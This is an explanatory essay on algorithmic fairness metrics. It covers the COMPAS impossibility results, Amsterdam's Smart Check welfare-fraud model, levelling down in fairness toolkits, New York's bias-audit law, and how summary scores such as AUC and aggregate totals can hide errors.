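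On the left, reoffenders score 73.3 percent on average in group A and 60 percent in group B. People who don't reoffend average 40 percent in group A and 26.7 percent in group B. The gap between the groups is 0.133 in both cases, and each gap has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. The weighted gaps add up to 0.032, as the identity requires.

Suppose the developer decides that the imbalance is unacceptable and gives everybody a score of 50 percent. The imbalance disappears, but 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B reoffend at that score, and the total gets larger. If the developer instead finds better evidence and can sort people into scores of 90 and 10 percent, the total shrinks:

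| Score | Mean squared error | Weighted imbalance | Weighted miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 |

Greater accuracy always reduces the total, although there can be a trade-off between accuracy and a particular fairness metric, as the second row shows. When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data, the total also fell as they gave the models more information about each defendant. When they applied standard software for removing bias, improving one fairness metric tended to worsen another and increase the total.

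A small total can hide two large gaps, because its terms can be positive or negative and a gap that hurts one group can cancel a gap that hurts the other. The mean squared error also measures accuracy only against the label, so a model that predicted hospital spending perfectly would have a total of zero and would still pass over sick Black patients.

The identity takes this simple form only for yes-or-no outcomes. For outcomes that vary by degree, Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the conflict disappears. The outcome is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. Group A makes up 90 percent of the people in the upper half and 10 percent of those in the lower half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. This score is calibrated and balanced even though it is imperfect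 and the groups differ. Real data will rarely meet these conditions, but a regulator shouldn't assume that the COMPAS result applies to forecasts of income or length of illness.

### Is nearly fair good enough?

Few people would insist that two error rates match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that if a developer tolerates gaps of up to 5 percentage points in each metric, and base rates are less than 20 points apart, many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value satisfy all three constraints.

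In theory, the Broward base rates allow a tool whose error rates and positive predictive values each differ by only about 5 points between Black and White defendants. It could have a false positive rate of 30 percent for Black defendants and 25 percent for White ones, false negative rates of 47 and 42 percent, and positive predictive values of about 65 and 60 percent. To get close to this with COMPAS scores, though, a court would probably need a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for White ones, which many people would consider unfair in itself. The 5-point gap in false positive rates would also still mean 50 extra false positives for every 1,000 Black defendants who would not have reoffended.

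Bell and colleagues also looked for approximately fair selections in five real datasets, covering 16 prediction tasks. For employment in New York, they found one at every list size they tried. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points, or for a Ukrainian-language exam, where the gap between boys and girls was only 6 points. The outcome was rare in the second exam, at about 7 percent overall, so the size of the gap alone does not reliably predict whether an approximately fair selection exists.

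These experiments have a serious weakness as evidence about real tools, because the program that chose the people already knew their outcomes. Bell and colleagues argue that if a suitable set of people exists, some model could select it. That is true, but the model might be little more than a list of names. A developer has to find the same people from their records before the outcomes are known, and the experiments don't show that anyone can.

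Another approach is to replace calibration with a weaker condition. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose one that keeps some of calibration's attractions and is compatible with equalized odds. This compatibility does not settle whether a court would find the weaker condition sufficient.

### Changing the base rates

All these results treat the base rates as fixed. In tax or benefits, where people choose whether to comply with a rule, the rule can influence how many do. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use this to remove the conflict between error rate balance and predictive parity. They first add randomness to the decisions so that both groups face the same error rates. They then adjust the rewards and penalties until both groups comply at the same rate. With equal error rates and equal base rates,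 predictive parity also holds.

In their model, a person complies if the cost of complying is less than the stakes multiplied by the resulting increase in the chance of a favourable decision. Suppose compliers get a favourable decision 75 percent of the time and others 25 percent of the time, an increase of 0.5. Costs in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. If the stakes are 2 for everyone, people comply when their cost is below 1, so 84 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second comply. To raise the second group's rate to 84 percent, the agency must double that group's stakes to 4.

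The groups then have the same confusion matrix, but the same decision has larger consequences for the group that finds compliance harder. Societies sometimes accept this, as when fines rise with income, but a court seems unlikely to adopt it for race. Equal stakes can also work if the groups overlap in the right way in how hard their members find compliance. Penn and Patty say their approach doesn't fit behaviour that has already happened or that people can't change, such as a criminal record or a disease.

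### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Some researchers think ProPublica chose the wrong metric, which would make the dilemma less serious. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed within the group, as well as on how the tool treats its members. In the example of the 60 defendants, suppose a judge detains everyone who scores 80 percent. The false positive rate is 33 percent in group A (4 out of 12) and 11 percent in group B (2 out of 18), even though the judge has treated people with the same risk the same way. To equalise the rates, the judge would have to release some people in group A while detaining equally risky or safer people in group B.

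In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) go further, arguing that imposing formal definitions of fairness typically produces policies that are worse than an available alternative on every goal in question.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the philosophical case with an example about coins. Each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75 percent chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5 percent chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60 percent chance and 10 have coins with a 40 percent chance. A forecaster reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 percent.

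In Hedden's example, two rooms each hold 20 people with coins of known bias, and a forecaster predicts heads for every coin that is more likely than not to land heads. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their biases, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, and the false negative rate is 10 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B. Predictive parity and demographic parity also fail, even though nobody was treated worse because of their room and the forecaster could not have done better. Hedden concludes that, of the statistical criteria he considers, only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness.

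The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but it is much less useful for deciding whether COMPAS is fair. A person's room has no effect on the coin, whereas race can affect where people live, how often the police stop them and what ends up in their records. Hedden acknowledges these differences and accepts that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument, made in reply, that some of the criteria may still be necessary for many of the decision systems now in use.

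Calibration is also a weak safeguard. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores applicants' incomes and credit histories and scores them only by neighbourhood. If Black and White applicants in each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to refuse loans to reliable Black applicants in poor areas. This resembles redlining, which is illegal.

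Some philosophers think what matters is that the bank could have made better predictions and chose not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and would have decision-makers give the harm from errors equal weight for each group. If a wrongful detention does more damage to people who are already poor, that could justify a different cut-off for them. Both views seem more promising than picking a ratio, but applying them requires information that a confusion matrix doesn't contain.

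### Base rates built on arrests

The whole conflict in Broward County arises from the gap between reoffending rates of 51 and 39 percent, and there are reasons to distrust that gap. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year limit incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this mistake lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. Chouldechova used the same data, so her base rates are probably too high. The mistake also affected the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but it barely changed the error rates central to ProPublica's complaint.

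A more difficult problem is that the label records arrests. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that if the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group will look more criminal in the data. The effect could be large. If 60 percent of each group reoffended, and the police arrested 85 percent of the Black reoffenders and 65 percent of the White ones, the recorded base rates would be 51 and 39 percent, the same as in Broward County.

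There is no evidence that those figures are true. But if they were, a score calibrated for arrests would be badly miscalibrated for crime. Among people with a 40 percent chance of arrest, about 47 percent of the Black defendants and 62 percent of the White defendants would have reoffended. The theorem's exception for equal base rates would also apply, but nobody could tell that from the arrest records.

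Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias than arrests for minor drug offences. That is probably an improvement, but it doesn't help with people whom judges keep in jail. They have no opportunity to reoffend, so developers usually leave them out of the data.

### From unequal errors to harm

The theorems don't cover penalties such as prison sentences, so they can't show by themselves that a metric harmed anyone. Chouldechova adds a hypothetical policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty than low-risk ones. Among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants then receive a longer average penalty than white defendants, and the difference equals the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalties were 6 and 18 months, ProPublica's figures would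 imply an average of about two and a half extra months, which equal predictive values would not reduce.

If the county instead used the same COMPAS scores to offer drug treatment and help finding work, people wrongly flagged as high risk would get help that others needed more. The main losers would be the White reoffenders whom the tool rated as low risk. An auditor therefore can't decide which error rate matters without knowing what happens to the people the tool flags.

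In the substitution test, replacing predictive parity with error rate balance changes the verdict on COMPAS from fair to biased, but it doesn't change any defendant's score or time in jail. The verdict matters when somebody acts on it. A county might buy the tool because it passes on predictive parity and never check who is wrongly flagged as high risk, or an agency might adjust a model until its preferred metric looks right, as Amsterdam did with a model for screening welfare applications.

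Some risk tools can be fairer than others, even though none can be perfect. A more accurate tool can have smaller gaps, and a vendor who cites the impossibility theorem should still have to explain the size of its own gaps. Abandoning the tool doesn't avoid the problem, because the arithmetic also constrains human judges, who have biases of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Albright on judges who could depart from the bail recommendations that came with risk scores. They were more likely to override the recommendation and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black.

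## What happens when one fairness metric becomes the pass mark

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand an applicant's bank statements, summon them to city hall or turn up at their home, and the investigation may delay payments. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped the model would flag fewer people for investigation and find more of the real errors.

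Amsterdam also wanted Smart Check to be fair. The national government had recently used an algorithm to look for child care benefit fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam therefore chose a fairness metric, tested Smart Check against it and was prepared to cancel the project if it failed. The city also gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and ran the journalists' tests on records that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

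### Four verdicts on the same model

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged it if the score was above 0.56. Nationality, gender and age were not among the 15. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four metrics:

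| Metric | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model was biased against non-Dutch people on three of the four metrics and against Dutch people on the fourth, the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong. Flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than other flagged applicants to have done nothing that warranted an investigation.

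Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, 137 of them wrongly. Based on the false positive rates, about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants had the label "investigation-worthy". Because these base rates differ, the impossibility theorems show that no imperfect model can treat the two groups equally on every fairness metric at once.

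### Why the city counted wrongful flags per applicant

Amsterdam chose the third metric, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that needless investigations hurt people, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric gave too much weight to the model's efficiency and too little to the effect on vulnerable groups.

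*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's guide for people who build its models, contains a decision tree that can lead to the same metric. The developer first decides whether fairness should concern who gets selected or who suffers from errors, then whether the labels can be trusted, and then whether the intervention is punitive or helpful. If it is punitive, the developer chooses whose risk matters most: people the model flags, people who don't deserve a flag, or everyone in the group. Choosing everyone in the group leads to Amsterdam's metric.

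The share of applicants wrongly flagged is also easier to calculate once a model is in use, because the city needs only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order. It seldom learns this, since investigators mostly look at the applications the model flags.

But equalizing this metric doesn't guarantee that people who don't deserve a flag have the same chance of getting one. The share of a group wrongly flagged equals its false positive rate multiplied by the share of its members who don't deserve a flag. A group with a smaller share of such people can therefore have a higher false positive rate and still pass. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share wrongly flagged down to the Dutch share of 13.70 percent, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have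 had a 34 percent chance of a flag, against 26 percent for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

It was also hard to answer yes to the tree's question about whether the labels could be trusted. The city admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" subjectively, and according to the handbook, fraudulent behaviour is difficult to measure.

### Reweighting the data

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found the opposite bias, against women and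 Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city gave more weight in training to Western applicants who deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who didn't, and less weight to the other two groups.

An invented example shows how the standard version of this technique works. Suppose the training data has 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones deserve investigation. If nationality made no difference, there would be 50 in each group. The developer multiplies each Western case that deserves investigation by 50/40, or 1.25, and each non-Western one by 50/60, or 0.83. For cases that don't deserve investigation, the weights are 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 50 percent, so the model gains less from any input that reveals nationality.

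Reweighting makes the groups look alike in training, but its calculation doesn't include wrongful flags, so the developer then has to check whether the metric has improved. In Amsterdam it had, and about equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were now wrongly flagged. In internal tests the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, told the reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

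Not all the other metrics improved, and the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. This could happen if, for example, the city removed 80 borderline flags from the 530 on non-Dutch applicants, and half of those 80 were wrong. The number of wrongful flags would fall from 177 to 137, the same as for Dutch applicants. But only 30 percent of the remaining flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 40 percent for Dutch applicants, widening the gap from 6 points to 9.

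Reweighting also increased the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city didn't notice, because its bias analysis had not looked at whether people had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem. He argued that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

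### The pilot in 2023

In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check to screen real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city dates it from April to July in its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*. In the same entry, the city told residents that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

After nearly 1,600 applications, the city found that the bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. De Koning's team wanted about another year to work on the model. In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot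 Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify.

The excess of flags probably came from the cut-off and the training data rather than the fairness metric. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas its caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. The same score implies a lower probability in a population where the outcome is much rarer. Suppose the true rate was 50 percent in training and 7 percent in the pilot, and nothing else differed. The odds at the cut-off are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by the real-world odds of 0.07/0.93 gives 0.096, so the city would have been investigating people at the cut-off who had about a 9 percent chance of a problem. The true rate in the pilot may have been higher than 7 percent, but Lighthouse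 Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversal is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause. Reweighting may have overcorrected, in which case the metric is partly responsible, because the city reweighted the data to pass. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from earlier ones, or the staff who judged the flags may have applied the vague label differently. The reversal could also be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a 22 percent difference between the sexes would come to 18 people, which could fairly easily be luck. The city could separate these explanations by running the original model on the pilot applications. If that model also disadvantaged Dutch applicants, reweighting was not the main cause.

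The metric's own contribution is easier to see in what the city believed before the pilot. Officials treated the closing of one gap, for one set of groups in one batch of applications, as permission to proceed.

### Passing by making people worse off

Amsterdam's metric counted a harm, but many fairness metrics measure only the difference between groups, which a developer can reduce by treating the better-off group worse. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down when it narrows the gap without helping the other group.

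An employer can meet the best-known pass mark in American employment law without helping the disadvantaged group. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the rate for the most favoured group. Suppose an online test passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, so the employer fails. If the employer rejects another 30 men, the ratio rises to 30/37, or 0.81, which meets the standard but leaves no woman better off. Passing 20 more women instead would also meet the standard, since 32/40 is exactly 0.80, but the employer would get no extra credit under the rule for doing so.

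Levelling down is less severe when the number of vacancies is fixed, because a job that one person loses goes to somebody else. If the same employer had exactly 700 places, it could pass by moving 12 of them from men to women. People can disagree about whether that is fair, but 12 women benefit. Levelling down is a greater danger where places are not scarce, as with qualifying tests, loans and many kinds of medical screening.

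Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system catches 80 percent of future cancers in White patients and 60 percent in Black patients. The developer lowers the cut-off for Black patients, which raises their detection rate to 70 percent but leads to some unnecessary scans. Lowering it further would cause more false alarms than the clinic will accept. If the metric is equal detection, there is still a 10-point gap, and the remaining way to close it is to miss more cancers in White patients.

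Software can do this even though no developer would choose to. A standard fairness program looks for the most accurate model that meets the equality requirement. It loses the least accuracy by changing the predictions the model is least confident about, since many of those were likely to be wrong anyway. The program therefore switches uncertain predictions in both groups, in opposite directions. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the better-off group's level would reduce accuracy more, because it would require changing predictions the model is more confident about.

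Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets about income and credit. Both narrowed the gap between groups by improving results for one group and worsening them for the other. A developer could easily overlook the losses, because the usual reports give only the gap, not each group's own rate. The examples don't prove that the losses were needless, since some may have been necessary for the gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap while lowering the average detection rate for every group.

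Their remedy is to make the pass mark a minimum that every group must reach. If the clinic required the system to catch at least 70 percent of cancers in each group, the system would pass after the first step. The developer would have no reason to harm White patients, because lowering a group's detection rate can't help the system reach the minimum. Somebody still has to choose that minimum, and a low one would leave large inequalities in place.

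### New York's law on hiring tools

Lighthouse Reports mentions that since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from screening staff with AI unless they conduct a bias audit. The rule, Local Law 144, requires an independent audit each year and a public summary of the results. The auditor must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

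The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although publishing it might help a rejected applicant sue. Even this limited duty seems to have had little effect. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Those tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

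The city's enforcement was not much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department responsible for the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The law was still in force then, and its main weakness was that employers could ignore it at little risk.

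Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. The order made a federal investigation of an employer with a poor ratio much less likely. Workers can still sue over disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act, which the order didn't repeal, and the order left New York's law in place.

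### Bias scores and who gets the job

Even a well-enforced pass mark is little use if the metric doesn't track the decisions made with the model. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) tested ten language models for this problem in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* They generated résumés for four real job listings, gave the candidates names suggesting different sexes and ethnicities, and had each model score the résumés. They then simulated an employer who hires the top scorers, and compared the resulting hiring gaps with what common bias metrics had predicted.

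For the résumés, the most common metric, the difference between two groups' average scores, was almost useless. Its correlation with the difference in the groups' hiring rates was only 0.13, and with the difference among qualified candidates it was −0.02. An auditor who used average scores to find the fairest model would often have chosen a more biased one. When the models graded essays by native and non-native speakers of English, the correlations were much higher, at 0.89 and 0.70.

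The likely reason is how the scores were distributed. Essay scores were fairly evenly spread, but résumé scores were lopsided with extreme outliers, and an employer with one vacancy cares only about the top scorer. Suppose five candidates from group A score 90, 50, 50, 50 and 50, and five from group B score 60, 59, 58, 57 and 56. Both groups average 58, so the usual metric shows no bias, but the job goes to the group A candidate who scored 90.

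Cyberey and colleagues recommend another metric, the rank-biserial correlation. It compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other, and subtracts the share of pairs the first group loses from the share it wins. It did far better in their experiments, with correlations of at least 0.86 on both tasks. But it would fail in the example above, where group A wins 5 of the 25 pairs and loses 20, so the tool appears to favour group B. New York's median test has the same weakness. Four of the five candidates from group B score above the median and only one from group A does, which gives group A an impact ratio of 0.25 even though one of its candidates gets the only job.

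The models in this experiment are old and mostly small, and the résumés were artificial, so the exact correlations may not hold for current hiring tools. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on the model. An auditor who knows how many people the employer will hire can simulate the hiring and count who gets hired.

### Correcting a gap that was hardly there

A pass mark can also encourage developers to fix models that need no fixing. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a Fairlearn tool that gives each group its own cut-off after training. Among 14 combinations of model and dataset in which groups' flag rates initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, the tool narrowed the gap in 9. In 4 combinations the rates were already within 5 points, and in 3 of those the gap grew:

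| Dataset and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans, logistic regression | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Consumer loans, gradient boosting | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Farm loans, logistic regression | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

This evidence is thin. The four cases come from two lending datasets, the groups are income bands and types of business rather than races or sexes, and all the gaps stayed well under the 10 points that researchers often treat as acceptable. The cases justify little more than looking at the gap before correcting it.

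The same experiment produced a more worrying result. Before the correction, the gradient boosting model for consumer loans predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. The model reached that ratio by predicting default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every income band, up from under 4 percent, although only 20 percent actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in the software's optimisation target, and Narla did not separate this effect from that of the fairness requirement. A lender who looked only at the ratio would have seen a success while denying loans to many reliable borrowers of every income.

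Very small groups can also distort the figures. One model trained on the COMPAS data had a gap in error rates of 100 percentage points, the largest possible, because the test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to about 30 points. A pass mark therefore needs a minimum group size, or one person's result can decide whether a model fails.

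### The case for a fixed number

One alternative to a pass mark is to have experts judge each system in context. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, leans toward this approach. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she argues that a metric can measure how many more men than women an algorithm selects but can't determine whether there is a good reason for the difference. Developers can also satisfy a demand for equal selection in many ways that have nothing to do with why anyone wanted equality.

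This is true, but a rule that depends on context is difficult to enforce. With a fixed limit of 0.80, an inspector can check a ratio of 0.75 in a minute, and an employer knows in advance which results would break the rule. *The Fairness Handbook* says there is no widely accepted way to set such limits and advises each project to agree on its own with the people affected. That is sensible if the project sets them before it sees any results. A team that chooses afterwards can nearly always find a metric and a limit that its model meets, as the four verdicts on Smart Check suggest.

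Agencies without a crude test often have no test at all. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Because Amsterdam had committed to a fairness metric and kept measuring it, the city discovered the reversed bias within months and stopped using its model.

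A fixed limit works better as a reason to investigate than as proof of fairness. A regulator could keep the four-fifths ratio, require companies to report each group's selection rate alongside it, and ask for an explanation whenever a company passes by lowering a group's rate. New York's published audits already contain selection rates, so this would add little work. It would also make sense to apply the same limit to decisions made by the people a model replaces. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

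## How summary scores hide errors

Amsterdam's metric counted wrongful flags at the cut-off its model used. Developers of risk scores more often publish the AUC, which measures how often people with the outcome score higher than people without it. The AUC covers every possible cut-off, but an agency normally uses only one, and a model with a high AUC can still make many errors at that cut-off.

### A high AUC and a rare outcome

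*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a Latin American government's model for finding children at risk, which the audit organisation Eticas examined in 2019 and 2020. The model scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for children in the top 5 percent. About 3 in 1,000 children had the outcome it predicts. Its AUC was 0.94, but at the cut-off in use it detected 73 percent of those children.

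The table applies the audit's rates to 100,000 children, assuming that the model flags exactly 5 percent. Eticas did not publish the resulting counts.

| | Had the outcome | Did not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 4.4 percent of the flags are correct, and the model misses 81 of the 300 children who have the outcome. A flagged child is still about 15 times as likely as the average child to have the outcome, which might justify offering the family a visit, but a flag would be a terrible basis for taking a child away.

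The AUC always compares one child who has the outcome with one who doesn't, however many there are of each, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard aren't quite right that the rarity of the outcome inflates it. Rarity changes the share of flags that are correct. If 30 percent of children had the outcome and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 87 percent of its flags would be correct, and the AUC would still be 0.94.

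The AUC also doesn't determine how many children the model finds. An AUC of 0.94 means that the average child with the outcome ranks below 6 percent of the children without it, or about 6,000 in every 100,000. If all 300 children with the outcome ranked just below the same 6,000, the AUC would be 0.94 and a list of the top 5,000 would contain none of them. The AUC would also be 0.94 if 282 of them ranked above everybody else and the other 18 ranked last, but the list would then contain 94 percent of them.

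The model predicts entry into a child protection programme that separates children from their families. The audit found that this outcome was chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best. The high AUC is therefore partly a result of choosing an easy target, and it doesn't show that the target was a good one. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, so the label is a proxy with much the same problem as hospital spending, and some of the 4,781 "wrong" flags may have been for children who needed help. The developers also left 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information out of both training and testing, so the AUC doesn't cover them, even though the model scores them every month.

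Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The 2026 paper doesn't name the country, so outsiders can't check the figures. Eticas doesn't know whether anyone followed its recommendations.

### When a total reverses the gap

Averaging over groups can hide errors too. Suppose a system looks for tumours at two clinics, one with a new scanner and one with an old scanner. In this invented example, the system finds a smaller share of women's tumours than of men's at both clinics:

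| | Women's tumours found | Men's tumours found |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 240 of 300 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Old scanner | 40 of 100 (40%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Both clinics | 280 of 400 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The system appears to work better for women overall because most of them went to the clinic with the new scanner. If the women had been evenly divided between the clinics, the system would have found 60 percent of tumours in both sexes.

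The classic case of Simpson's paradox is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) uses as a warning about group comparisons. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but most departments in the comparison admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants.

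The right figures depend on the question. The departmental figures are better for finding out whether admissions staff favoured men. Somebody who wants to know why the university had so few women should also look at the total, and might ask why the departments that women preferred had so few places. In the tumour example, a developer needs the figures for each scanner to fix the software, while a health department also needs to know how many tumours the clinics are missing in total.

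### Equal totals at Barcelona's job agency

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, helps match job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue and draw up shortlists, and employers then choose whom to hire. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

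Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that employers hired women at about 93 percent of the rate for men, comfortably above the four-fifths mark. The shortlists looked less equal once the audit split them by type of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
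|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 a year | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 a year | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

There was no significant difference for jobs paying less than €15,000. The agency also matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. The records included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or somebody may have removed them from the dataset.

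The audit shows that the equal total didn't reflect the gaps at earlier stages, but it doesn't show who caused them. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the full-time gap because analysts, not candidates, do the matching. Yet the data contained nothing about skills or experience, and 24 percent of the records lacked the candidate's gender. The hiring total is also less reliable than it looks, because the agency doesn't systematically collect information on what happens after it sends employers a shortlist.

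### Which metrics average across groups

Statisticians call a metric collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its values in the groups. No overall value shows the group results by itself, but a collapsible metric's overall value must lie between the best and worst of them.

| Metric | Weighted average of the groups? | Weight given to each group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Its share of all people |
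| False negative rate | Yes | Its share of people with the outcome |
| False positive rate | Yes | Its share of people without the outcome |
| Positive predictive value | Yes | Its share of flagged people |
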